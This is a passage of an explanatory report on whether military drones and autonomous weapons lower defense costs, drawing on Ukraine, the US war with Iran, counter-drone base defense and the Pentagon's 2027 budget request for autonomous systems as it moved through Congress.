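A more expensive drone can lower the cost of destroying a target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that guidance software raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, so operators needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If a basic drone costs $500, eight or nine cost about $4,250. If the software raises the price to $750, one or two cost about $1,100, so destroying a target costs 74 percent less even though each drone costs 50 percent more.

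Ukraine responded to that improvement by tripling its planned drone purchases rather than buying fewer, because its army had far more Russian targets than it could hit. This is the rebound effect again, though the extra drones are hard to call a waste for a country fighting off an invasion.

Ukrainian officials have attributed 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties to drones, but that doesn't show that drones replaced artillery. When American aid stalled in early 2024 and shells ran short, Ukrainian units used FPV drones to make up some of the shortfall, then went back to using both when more shells arrived. A Czech government-led effort delivered about 1.5 million large shells to Ukraine in 2024 and about 1.8 million in 2025, while Ukraine's drone purchases were growing fastest.

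The armies did not shrink either. The spending figures below come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks military budgets worldwide. They are in dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and the figure for Russia is an estimate.

| | 2021 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's service members | About 250,000 | 880,000 in January 2025 |
| Russia's authorized service members | About 1 million | 1.5 million from December 2024 |
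| Ukraine's military spending | $5.9 billion | $64.7 billion in 2024 |
| Russia's military spending | $65.9 billion | $149 billion in 2024 |

Ukraine's original 2026 budget set aside 2.8 trillion hryvnias for defense and security, about 27 percent of the country's economic output. Russia's set aside 12.9 trillion rubles for national defense, about 4 percent less than the 13.5 trillion in its 2025 budget. That was still more than three times the 2021 amount, before adjusting for inflation. Russia made the cut as oil revenue was falling and the government was raising taxes, so it is weak evidence that automation saved money.

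Ukraine also uses ground robots to carry ammunition and food to the front, bring back wounded soldiers and lay mines, and officials planned to field about 15,000 of them in 2025. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had taken a Russian position and captured soldiers there using only drones and ground robots. These machines almost certainly save lives, since drones make the last few miles to the front the most dangerous part of a supply trip.

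Ukraine was short of infantry, and in April 2024 it lowered the minimum age for mobilization from 27 to 25. Robots that do jobs the army can't fill don't shrink its payroll. Drones also need crews. An FPV pilot usually works with at least one other person, who navigates, prepares the explosives or flies a second drone to watch, and others build, repair and deliver the aircraft.

Without drones, Ukraine would probably have needed even more soldiers and shells, or lost more ground. Drones may therefore have saved it a lot of money, but nobody can measure that saving, and it didn't lower the budget.

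### What the war with Iran cost the United States

The United States and Israel struck Iran in June 2025 and began a full-scale war on February 28, 2026. A ceasefire slowed the fighting in April, but strikes later resumed. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the war had cost the Pentagon $38 billion through July and would cost $2 billion to $3 billion more each month if fighting continued, according to Roll Call's *Iran war has cost $38 billion and counting, CBO says* (2026). The Pentagon didn't answer the CBO's requests for information, so CBO analysts relied largely on public reports.

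Others reached similar totals. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in July that the war had cost $37.5 billion, and the Pentagon's inspector general counted $33.4 billion through June 29, including State Department costs. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* gives about $40 billion, with a range of $34 billion to $42 billion. That estimate includes damage to bases, which the Congressional Budget Office and the inspector general left out. The Congressional Budget Office also left out future care for wounded veterans and extra maintenance for worn equipment.

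Replacing munitions accounts for more than half of the cost of U.S. operations against Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026) gives the Congressional Budget Office's breakdown of the cost of replacing those used through August 1.

| Munitions | Replacement cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-defense interceptors | $13.1 billion | 60% |
| Land-attack cruise missiles | $7.3 billion | 34% |
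| Everything else | $1.2 billion | 6% |
| Total | $21.7 billion | 100% |

The Pentagon's own estimate was higher, at $27.7 billion.

In an August news article that the Congressional Research Service cites, officials said that American forces had fired about 1,700 Patriot, 200 THAAD and 150 Standard Missile interceptors. Dividing $13.1 billion by those 2,050 interceptors gives an average of $6.4 million each. That average is consistent with a Patriot price of about $4 million, because THAAD and some Standard missiles cost much more.

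Cheap drones caused only part of this expense. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in May that the United States and its partners had intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles. At $35,000 each, those drones cost Iran about $210 million. Even if American crews had fired each of their 1,700 Patriots at a different drone, they would have stopped at most 28 percent of the drones. Fighters, guns, cheaper missiles and partners' defenses must have stopped most of the rest. Much of the Patriot bill must have come from ballistic missiles, which armies have used since the Second World War and which no cheap interceptor can stop.

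### Running short

The inspector general found that the war had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls" and exposed bottlenecks in the factories that make replacements, according to the Congressional Research Service. President Donald Trump said in September that the United States had more munitions than it could ever use.

The Pentagon doesn't publish the size of its interceptor stocks, so estimates of what remains differ. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the United States had probably used between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* put the prewar Patriot stock at about 2,000. If so, 1,700 launches would have used 85 percent of it, not counting new deliveries. Park estimated that under 1,000 Patriot and about 250 THAAD interceptors remained when renewed war threatened in July.

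Money alone can't rebuild missile stocks quickly. Lockheed Martin makes about 600 Patriot missiles a year and plans to reach 2,000 by 2030, according to Small Wars Journal. At the current rate, replacing 1,700 would take almost three years if every new missile went to American forces, but 18 other countries also use the system. The Congressional Budget Office expects that rebuilding stocks of some interceptors will take at least five years, even with faster production.

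In July the Pentagon announced a seven-year, $58.6 billion agreement with Lockheed Martin for Patriot production (Al-Monitor, 2026). That averages $8.4 billion a year, or 45 percent of the most the defense budget could save by replacing a tenth of active-duty troops with machines that cost nothing. The Pentagon would have spent some of that money on Patriots even without the war, because the Army also wants them for a possible conflict with China.

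The shortage of interceptors reportedly persuaded Trump to call off a major attack on Iran, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The Pentagon also moved weapons to the Middle East from Asia and Europe, leaving those two regions with fewer for emergencies.

### Cheaper ways to attack

The American strikes are a better example of saving money. By the ceasefire, American forces had fired 13,629 munitions at more than 13,000 targets. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs $2.6 million and an ordinary bomb with a guidance kit costs $100,000, according to a breakdown of the war's cost reported by JNS, a news service. Once the coalition had shut down most of Iran's air defenses, coalition aircraft could fly close enough to use the cheaper bombs.

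News reports and CSIS estimates cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Munitions Used vs. Iran Will Take Years to Replace* suggest that American forces had used about 1,000 Tomahawks and more than 1,000 of the similar air-launched JASSM missiles. CSIS estimates that a JASSM, like a Tomahawk, costs around $2.6 million. Together the two types made up about 15 percent of the munitions and cost about $5.2 billion. If all the other munitions were $100,000 bombs, they would have cost $1.2 billion. The saving from using bombs instead of missiles owed little to new automation, because guided bombs have existed for decades and usually need an expensive crewed aircraft to drop them.

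The United States also used LUCAS, a new attack drone that CSIS describes as an inexpensive clone of the Shahed. It reportedly costs about $35,000, one seventy-fourth as much as a Tomahawk missile. Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology, 120-day edition* says the military used it in unspecified numbers, probably to overwhelm Iranian defenses so that other weapons could get through. In that role, LUCAS supplements the other weapons rather than replacing them.

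If there were more LUCAS drones, they could replace some Tomahawk missiles. The drones carry much smaller warheads and are easier to shoot down, so suppose it takes ten to do the work of one Tomahawk. Each Tomahawk replaced would then save $2.25 million, and replacing 500 would save about $1.1 billion, or 3 percent of what the war had cost through July. But ten drones can't always do what one large missile can, such as destroy a deep bunker.

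### The Reapers

Three American officials said in August that the military had lost at least 45 MQ-9 Reaper drones, according to the October version of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Early reports gave an outdated figure of 24, which came from an April 9 news report, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Research Service says 42 U.S. aircraft were lost or damaged*.

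The Washington Post, which reported that number, put the losses at about a quarter of the available fleet. Pandey's *US Lost 45 MQ-9 Reaper Drones In War* gives a price of $30 million to $50 million per drone and a total of about $1.3 billion, which matches the low end of that range. At $50 million each, the losses would come to $2.25 billion. Some of the Reapers crashed after losing contact with their operators, according to Ynet's *25% of US Reaper drone fleet lost in war with Iran* (2026), so more autonomy might have saved a few.

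A Reaper costs $30 million, about as much as the drone wingmen that the Air Force wants to be able to lose in combat. Losing 45 in less than six months was expensive, and whether using Reapers saved money depends on what commanders would have used instead. The 45 Reapers were worth about as much as ten F-35s, so they paid for themselves if they kept at least ten fighters from being shot down, even before counting the pilots. But fighters are faster and harder to hit, so commanders would have lost fewer than 45 of them on the same missions.

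In March, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* credited Reaper drones with helping to keep crewed fighters from being shot down over hostile territory. A few weeks later, Iran shot down an F-15E, and the search for its crew added to the cost. American forces had to destroy two MC-130J transport planes that were supporting the search, and a rescue helicopter came back damaged. The loss of a Reaper would not have required a rescue mission, because it has no crew aboard.

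### Guarding every base

Drones have also created a new expense far from any front. Unidentified drones have flown over military installations in the United States, and Iranian attacks have damaged or destroyed hundreds of American military buildings and other structures across the Middle East.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated what it would cost to protect a typical American installation, five miles on each side, from small drones. Its most complete option has several layers because no single device can do the job. Four radars at the corners track drones from about six miles away. Twelve radio systems around the edge detect the link between a drone and its operator and jam it. Four interceptor systems shoot down or ram drones that keep coming, and 16 handheld jammers serve as a last line of defense. A command system connects the fixed equipment.

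All of this would cost about $74 million to buy and install, and $5 million a year to support. The office expects the equipment may need replacing every four or five years as drones improve. If the Army added soldiers to run the system in three shifts, it would need a company of 66 at each site for $6.6 million a year. The yearly totals below are based on these figures.

| Yearly cost | One site | 100 sites |
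|---|---|---|
| Purchase, spread over four or five years | $15 million to $19 million | $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion |
| Support | $5 million | $0.5 billion |
| Added soldiers | $6.6 million | $0.7 billion |
| Total | $26 million to $30 million | $2.6 billion to $3.0 billion |

The second purchase would cost a little less if the services could reuse the towers and power lines. If the services used soldiers they already had, as the office expects, they wouldn't have to pay for more people, but 6,600 soldiers would have less time for other work.

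The office counted 824 military installations and judged that its two most capable options could protect the important areas of more than 90 percent of them. Giving 742 sites the full system, without extra soldiers, would cost $15 billion to $17 billion a year, nearly as much as the maximum of $18.5 billion that the defense budget could save by cutting one in ten troops. No official has proposed giving that many sites the full system.

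Relying only on the radio systems would be cheaper, at about $13 million per site, but they are useless against a drone that trails a fiber-optic cable or flies by itself, because there is no radio signal to find or jam. An attacker can therefore defeat a $13 million defense with a few hundred dollars of cable and push the base toward buying radars and interceptors. Even the full system covers only drones less than ten feet long, which excludes the Shahed.

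Good defenses could still be worth the money. A $74 million system that saved one F-35 would save almost twice its purchase price. It is a better buy for a base full of fighters than for a storage depot, so the Pentagon can limit the cost by choosing which sites to protect.

### Can a small state afford to hold off a large one?

The best argument that drones save money is that a small state can use cheap ones to make victory too expensive for a larger state to pursue. The small state can afford these drones, and it doesn't have to match the larger state's tanks, ships and aircraft.

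Ukraine is the strongest case that cheap drones have made war cheaper. By SIPRI's figures, its military spending in 2024 was 43 percent of Russia's, yet Russia could not defeat it. The 4.5 million drones Ukraine planned to buy in 2025 would cost $2.6 billion, about 4 percent of its 2024 military spending. Probably no other weapon could have done as much damage for the same money.

Ukraine still had to cover the remaining 96 percent, which included pay for hundreds of thousands of soldiers, shells and vehicle repairs, and it needed foreign money to do so. Its military spending came to 34 percent of economic output in 2024, compared with about 7 percent in Russia. It also needed expensive weapons for threats that drones can't stop. The United States has sent Ukraine more than 600 Patriot missiles, according to Small Wars Journal. At $4 million each, those would cost $2.4 billion, almost as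 much as the 4.5 million drones.

Iran spent less than the United States. SIPRI put Iran's military budget at about $7.9 billion in 2024, an estimate that may miss some spending, while the United States will need $13.1 billion just to replace the interceptors it fired. Cheap weapons helped Iran keep fighting, and it was still launching attacks in September 2026, after months of war with the world's most expensive military. But they didn't protect it from heavy damage. American forces alone carried out more than 13,500 strikes on Iran in the first 38 days, and the cost of rebuilding doesn't appear in any arms budget.

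A small country that deterred an attack would avoid those losses and might then manage with a modest budget for many years. This is a reasonable hope for a state behind a narrow sea or mountains, where an invader has to cross open ground or water. The state would still need some protection against ballistic missiles, and its rival would have to buy better defenses, so part of the savings would become the rival's expense.

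The advantage is also easy to copy. Russia began firing Iranian-designed Shaheds at Ukraine in September 2022 and was soon building its own. Less than four years later, the United States fired its own copy of the Shahed at Iran.

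## What are governments spending on autonomous weapons, and what are they cutting?

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for one office that develops and buys uncrewed weapons. South Korea spent less than that on its entire armed forces in 2025. In the same request, the Pentagon sought more troops, more pay and more crewed aircraft, and proposed only a few cuts, which suggests that the uncrewed weapons are largely adding to people and older weapons rather than replacing them.

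News reports often don't distinguish between the stages of American defense spending. The president requests an amount, then Congress passes an authorization act, which sets policy and recommends spending but provides no money, and appropriations acts, which provide it. Reconciliation acts can also provide money. The 2027 figures below are requests or amounts in draft bills, not enacted appropriations.

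### From Replicator to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The office grew out of Replicator, a program that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched in 2023 to field thousands of drones cheap enough to lose in combat within two years, mainly with China in mind. Hicks had predicted $500 million for fiscal 2024, but the spending bill Congress released in March 2024 provided $200 million, according to *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill* (Albon, 2024). The Pentagon requested another $500 million for 2025. After the change of administration, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) absorbed Replicator. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026.

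The 2027 request would multiply the group's budget by 242, to about $54 billion, or 3.6 percent of the $1.5 trillion national defense request. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office. Another $21 billion for counter-drone weapons, munitions and programs such as the Air Force's drone wingmen brings the total to about $75 billion, or 5 percent of the request.

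The factor of 242 exaggerates the growth because the services were already buying drones through their own budgets. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) gives a better baseline. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defenses against drones, a total of $16.5 billion. The 2027 request is about four and a half times that total, though the two years' categories may not match exactly.

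A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the group could take up to five years to spend nearly all of the money, or two if necessary. Over five years, that would average about $10.7 billion a year, less than the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in 2026 alone. The official said the money would cover purchases, training, operations and upkeep, with spending highest in the early years.

At $142,000 per service member, the military would have to cut about 75,000 people for personnel savings to cover the group's budget at $10.7 billion a year. On the two-year schedule, it would have to cut about 189,000, more than the whole Marine Corps.

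Officials asked for the money as research funding. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the Joint Staff, said drones now change in weeks, so the Pentagon would not settle on one design and "procure it forever". This approach avoids stockpiling obsolete drones, but the Pentagon will have to keep paying for updates as long as the enemy keeps adapting.

### What happened to the request

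Only $1 billion of the group's money was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion, 98 percent of the total, depended on a $350 billion reconciliation bill that Congress had not written. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, acting comptroller Jules Hurst said the department sought reconciliation money because it allows more time to commit the funds, suits one-time increases and works well for technology that changes quickly.

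The table shows the request's progress through Congress. The figures for the group come from the Congressional Research Service, except in the last row, where they come from *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its draft bill.

| Stage | Defense total | Autonomous Warfare Group |
|---|---|---|
| President's request, April | $1.15 trillion regular, $350 billion reconciliation | $1 billion regular, $53.6 billion reconciliation |
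| House and Senate authorization bills, as their committees wrote them in June | About $1.15 trillion | $1 billion in each |
| House committee's appropriations bill, June | $1.07 trillion | $1 billion |
| House budget resolution, July, setting a limit for reconciliation | $60 billion for defense | Not specified |
| Senate committee's draft appropriations bill, November | $1.07 trillion | About $4 billion |

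The appropriations totals are lower than the authorization totals mainly because separate bills pay for military construction and nuclear warheads.

The House resolution would leave little for drones even if the Senate agreed to it. In June the White House asked for another $67.1 billion for the Pentagon, mostly for the war with Iran. Republicans then tried to cover most of those needs through reconciliation, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026). The autonomous group's request alone would use 89 percent of the $60 billion.

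In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Democrats then won the midterm elections, which left Republicans until January to pass a bill without Democratic votes. On November 12, President Trump renewed his call for the full $350 billion package, and Hegseth called that sum a minimum (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*).

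Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, disagreed. He said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" and that any smaller one would have to deal with the budget shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) reports that the Democrat expected to succeed him has talked of capping defense at $1 trillion, which would hold spending close to its 2026 level. The White House has since looked for a different way to get its budget through (Aviation Week, *Trump Administration Shifts Defense Budget Tactic Given Midterm Votes*, 2026).

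The fiscal year has begun. In the summer each chamber passed its own stopgap bill to fund the government at 2026 levels into December. Under a stopgap, the Pentagon can't start new programs or raise production rates unless Congress writes an exception, and the stopgap doesn't extend money from the earlier reconciliation law.

### What the Senate chose to rescue

The Senate draft moves almost $69 billion from the reconciliation request into the regular budget. The programs senators moved, and how much of each they moved, are a good guide to what Congress will fund when it can't fund everything. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

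| Program | Reconciliation request | Moved into the Senate draft | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New multiyear munitions contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 93% |
| Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for US territory | $17.1 billion | $9.4 billion | 55% |
| F-35 fighters | $12.3 billion | $5.7 billion | 46% |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $53.6 billion | $3 billion | 6% |

Senators put almost twice as much of the rescued money into a crewed fighter as into the autonomous group. This may reflect the request's lack of detail more than senators' views on drones. Munitions makers and Lockheed Martin have contracts, factories and known prices, while the Pentagon had published little about what the group would buy. CSIS noted that about 70 percent of the reconciliation request would go to accounts managed from the Pentagon's central offices, with limited public detail. The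 Senate's authorization bill would withhold some of the group's money until the Pentagon delivered overdue reports.

The draft's total is only $25 million below the president's regular request for the same accounts, so the committee had to find the extra money inside the bill. It did this partly by paying for large ships in installments. For 2027, the draft provides part of the price of three submarines, a frigate, two amphibious ships and a carrier overhaul. This frees money for munitions and leaves the rest of the cost for later budgets.

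Senators also objected to one-time money on principle. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the funds. The committee had an interest in making this point, because reconciliation lets the armed services committees write defense spending, a power appropriators usually hold. The slow pace still suggests that money alone doesn't get weapons built quickly.

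### Did the machines replace anyone?

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved all 40,100 of the extra active-duty troops that the Pentagon requested for 2027.

| Service | 2027 end strength in the Senate bill | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 469,000 | +15,000 |
| Navy | 356,600 | +12,000 |
| Air Force | 330,400 | +8,900 |
| Marine Corps | 173,700 | +1,400 |
| Space Force | 13,200 | +2,800 |
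| Total | 1,342,900 | +40,100 |

At the average cost of a service member, the additional troops would cost about $5.7 billion a year once all had joined. The same legislation would allow the Pentagon to set up a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, a top-level headquarters that would need its own staff.

Personnel spending would rise along with the size of the force. The table compares the regular 2026 budget that Congress authorized with the 2027 request. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service, are in current dollars, and exclude reconciliation funding.

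| Category | 2026 authorized, $ billions | 2027 requested, $ billions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 161.7 | 257.1 | +59% |
| Research, development, test and evaluation | 145.7 | 218.8 | +50% |
| Operation and maintenance | 291.5 | 338.6 | +16% |
| Military personnel | 193.2 | 205.1 | +6% |
| Whole department | 855.7 | 1,099.7 | +29% |

Personnel spending would grow by $11.9 billion, entirely because of the 3.6 percent pay raise and the larger force. Its share of the regular budget would fall from 22.6 to 18.7 percent only because spending on weapons and research would grow much faster. The smaller share is therefore not a sign that machines are replacing people.

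Automation could still replace soldiers. A drone delivered in 2028 can't reduce the 2027 payroll, and troops need to learn new equipment before the services can give up the old. Admirals and generals may also be asking for troops to fill gaps unrelated to drones. But a government that expected large personnel savings would have some reason to hold the force steady while it waited for them, and this one chose to add troops.

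### Which crewed weapons lost money

The Congressional Research Service lists the Pentagon's funding requests for purchases and research in its main aircraft and ship programs. The totals below divide that list into crewed and uncrewed programs. They include reconciliation money but leave out the autonomous group.

| | Crewed | Uncrewed |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | $67.8 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Ships and undersea vehicles | $66.0 billion | $1.0 billion |

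Crewed aircraft and ships would get more than twice as much as uncrewed systems, even if the group's full $54.6 billion is counted as uncrewed spending. The drone wingmen would get $2.6 billion, compared with $36 billion for the crewed fighters they are supposed to fly beside. The Navy requested $1.8 billion to begin a new class of battleship, nearly twice what it requested for all its uncrewed vessels.

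In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technologist, offered to give up some expensive weapons for drones, but only if budget reconciliation failed. He compared the choice to balancing a portfolio, according to *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026). He acknowledged that Congress decides what to fund.

The request did make some cuts. It included no money to buy the E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar plane that directs other aircraft, and enough for only one UH-60 Black Hawk and five CH-47 Chinook helicopters. Drones were not an obvious replacement for the E-7A, since the same request included $3.2 billion for the E-2D Hawkeye, another crewed radar plane.

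House appropriators resisted even these cuts. Their bill would provide $1.55 billion for the E-7A, after department leaders signaled they wanted to continue the program after all, according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026). It would also raise Black Hawk funding from $70 million to $690 million and more than double Chinook funding. The RQ-4 drone has still not replaced the U-2 spy plane. Another provision would stop the Air Force from retiring more than two of its U-2s, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026).

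Plans for the F-35 are far from what Michael suggested. The administration requested 32 jets in the regular budget and another 53 through reconciliation. When the reconciliation bill stalled, the Senate draft added 25 jets to the regular budget for $4.1 billion, which would bring the order to 57. The administration could have used the stalled bill to trade fighters for drones if it had wanted to, but the senators who wrote the draft chose to add jets.

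### South Korea has fewer soldiers and a larger budget

In the United States, personnel savings depend on Congress agreeing to a smaller force. South Korea's force is shrinking regardless, because it relies on conscripts and decades of low birth rates have left fewer young men to call up. The military shrank 20 percent, from about 563,000 troops in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, according to a defense ministry report that a lawmaker released in August 2025. The ministry estimated that the military was 50,000 troops short of what it needed to stay ready for war.

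Planners want machines to fill part of the gap. Robots, uncrewed vehicles and cameras that use AI to spot intruders would take over guard duty, reconnaissance and supply runs from conscripts, especially along the border with North Korea. The amount of such work is fairly fixed, which makes savings more likely.

The defense budget still rose from 46.7 trillion won in 2019 to 61.2 trillion won (about $44 billion) in 2025, an increase of 31 percent. Consumer prices rose by about a sixth in that time, so the real increase was roughly 12 percent. Lawmakers approved 65.9 trillion won for 2026. Spending per service member rose 64 percent before inflation between 2019 and 2025, from about 83 million won to 136 million won.

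Part of the reason is that the remaining soldiers cost more. A conscript sergeant's monthly pay rose from about 406,000 won in 2019 to 1.5 million won in 2025. Conscripts are also cheap compared with volunteers, as they were in Britain when National Service ended, so losing 113,000 people saved much less than it would have in an all-volunteer force.

South Korea's army has shrunk, but the country still faces North Korea, which has more than a million troops and a growing nuclear arsenal. Seoul has been buying missiles, fighters and missile defenses to deter the North. The United States has also pressed South Korea to pay for more of its own defense, and in 2025 Seoul said it planned to raise military spending to 3.5 percent of GDP.

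The machines may be saving money compared with the alternative. Without them, South Korea might have to lengthen military service, which takes young people out of the workforce, or hire many more professional soldiers. Replacing 50,000 missing troops at the average American cost would take about $7 billion a year, a sixth of South Korea's 2025 defense budget, though Korean salaries are lower. The machines would then be slowing the budget's growth.

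### China and Britain

In 2015 Chinese President Xi Jinping announced a cut of 300,000 troops, which brought the armed forces down to about 2 million. The official defense budget doubled from 887 billion yuan that year to 1.78 trillion yuan in 2025, before adjusting for inflation. The money went largely to ships, aircraft, missiles and better-paid, better-trained personnel. Automation was not the reason for the troop cut, but the budget's growth is relevant to whether a smaller, more technical force would cost less.

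China doesn't publish what it spends on autonomous weapons, so the total is unknown. A military parade in September 2025 showed that China has built uncrewed combat aircraft, large undersea drones and four-legged robots, but not how many or at what price. SIPRI estimates that China's military spending was $314 billion in 2024, well above the official figure, and some research on military AI may sit in civilian budgets that neither figure includes.

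Britain's June 2025 defense review proposed that crewed vehicles supply only a fifth of the army's striking power, reusable drones two-fifths, and shells, missiles and single-use drones the rest. The government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during the current Parliament. Over five years, that averages about £800 million a year, or about 1.3 percent of an annual defense budget of roughly £62 billion.

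The same review kept the regular army at a minimum of 73,000 soldiers, and ministers hoped to raise it to 76,000 in the next Parliament. Britain had already cut its army for decades, so there were not many soldiers left to replace. Its plan fits the Hoover Institution's version of automation, in which the army gets more force from about the same number of people and the defense budget goes up.

### A race to spend, or a race to adopt?

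Paul Scharre has argued since 2021 that countries are competing to adopt military AI, though he doubts that this is an arms race. He estimated that AI took up only about 1 percent of the American defense budget. Much of the technology comes from civilian companies, so any army can buy something close to the best. The advantage goes to whoever first reorganizes units, trains people and removes slow procurement rules.

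The 2027 request seems to challenge his figure. Besides the $54.6 billion for the autonomous group, the Pentagon asked for $29.5 billion for a separate initiative called the Artificial Intelligence Arsenal. Together they would take 5.8 percent of the department's $1.45 trillion. Congress has been willing to put a very different amount in the regular budget.

| 2027 proposal | Amount | Share of the total it belongs to |
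|---|---|---|
| Request: autonomous group and AI Arsenal | $84.1 billion | 5.8% |
| Senate draft: all drone and counter-drone work it highlights | $6.2 billion | 0.6% |
| Senate draft: autonomous group alone | About $4 billion | 0.4% |

These shares only roughly measure what Scharre estimated. Some of the group's drones may have little AI, since a person can steer a cheap drone by video, and AI software is also part of programs that the table leaves out, such as the F-35 and the Maven targeting system. Adding those could bring the Senate's share back to about 1 percent or a little more. His estimate therefore fits the budget that Congress seems likely to pass, but would need revising if the full request became law.

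Some evidence also supports his view that adoption is the harder part. The Pentagon has been slow to commit its 2025 reconciliation money, and it has begun 21 of the last 27 fiscal years under stopgap funding or in a shutdown. Ukraine buys millions of drones for less than a twentieth of what the Pentagon requested for one office, which suggests that speed and simple designs matter at least as much as budget size.

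The American defense budget was about $862 billion in fiscal 2025. The full 2027 request would raise it 68 percent in two years, well past the 50 percent that counted as an arms race in Wilmes and van Waas's simulation. A budget of $1.1 trillion would raise it 28 percent, short of that threshold. Autonomous weapons would cause only a small part of either increase.

### What else is pushing budgets up

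The Department of Defense's 2027 request is $441 billion larger than its 2026 budget. Drones and defenses against them account for about $58 billion of the increase, or 13 percent, measured against the $16.5 billion the Pentagon sought for them for 2026. Without that $58 billion, the request would still have been about $1.39 trillion.

The largest requests, listed below, can't be added up because they overlap. For example, a submarine that carries nuclear missiles counts as both a ship and a nuclear weapon.

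| Purpose | 2027 request, including reconciliation |
|---|---|
| Expanding factories and supplies of critical minerals | $113 billion |
| Aircraft of all kinds | $102 billion |
| Missiles and munitions | $95 billion |
| Ships and maritime systems | $87 billion |
| Missile defense | $82 billion |
| Drones and counter-drone systems | $75 billion |
| Nuclear weapons and the systems that deliver them | $71 billion |

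The nuclear weapons figure comes from *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026), which calculated that it was 15 percent more than the Pentagon had proposed a year earlier. Missile defense has grown because interceptors used against Iran need to be replaced and because of Golden Dome, although the Senate committee's draft would give Golden Dome far less than the president wanted. The Republicans who wrote the draft warned that relying on reconciliation threatened the program's success, according to *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026).

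Automation contributes to some of these costs. Cheap enemy drones are one reason armies need more interceptors, and some of the factory money would go to companies that make batteries and motors for drones. The 13 percent figure therefore probably underestimates what uncrewed weapons add to the request. They are still very unlikely to be the main cause, because nuclear missiles, submarines and fighters would be expensive even if drones didn't exist.

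SIPRI put world military spending at about $2.88 trillion for 2025, up from $2.72 trillion a year earlier, in current dollars. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, rearmament in Europe and tension over Taiwan explain most of the recent growth better than AI does. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's budget request equals less than 2 percent of the world total.

Alliance spending targets can keep automation from reducing defense budgets. At a 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO members agreed to spend 5 percent of their economic output on defense and security by 2035, including 3.5 percent on core military needs. Such a target ties spending to the size of the economy rather than the price of weapons. If Britain saved £500 million a year by using robots to guard its bases, it would have to spend that money on other military needs to meet the 3.5 percent target.

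## Who gains from military AI if it does not save money?

Almost everyone who helps decide whether to buy a military machine can gain from the purchase even if total spending rises. Governments get protection, the armed services get money and missions, companies get sales, and legislators get factories in their districts. Taxpayers would gain from a smaller budget, but each would gain very little. Even if free machines replaced a tenth of the active-duty force, the defense budget could shrink by $18.5 billion a year, or about $54 per American.

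### Governments

A government that is short of recruits, as South Korea is of conscripts, can gain from a machine that fills an otherwise empty post, even though the machine adds to the budget.

Machines also reduce the political damage from casualties. Anduril co-founder Palmer Luckey argued in a Hoover Institution interview (2026) that Americans would not support another large ground war, even for a just cause. "I don't think we have another D-Day in us," he said. In CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*, he said that letting one person command 100 aircraft would put far fewer American lives at risk. Luckey sells those aircraft, but politicians have their own reasons to agree. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they weigh safety rules. By that measure, saving a fighter's two-person crew is worth about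 as much as a drone wingman costs, though none of that value returns to the defense budget.

Governments also fear falling behind. In the contest model, a state that kept its savings while its rival bought more weapons would almost certainly lose. That fear now affects how the Pentagon buys as well as how much. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favors tighter oversight, traces the overhaul of Pentagon buying rules to worries about losing an AI arms race. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in November 2025 that the aim was to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, to lower the chance of entering a war without the weapons it needs, the Pentagon will accept a higher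 chance of paying for ones that disappoint, which may be sensible but isn't a plan to save money.

### The armed services

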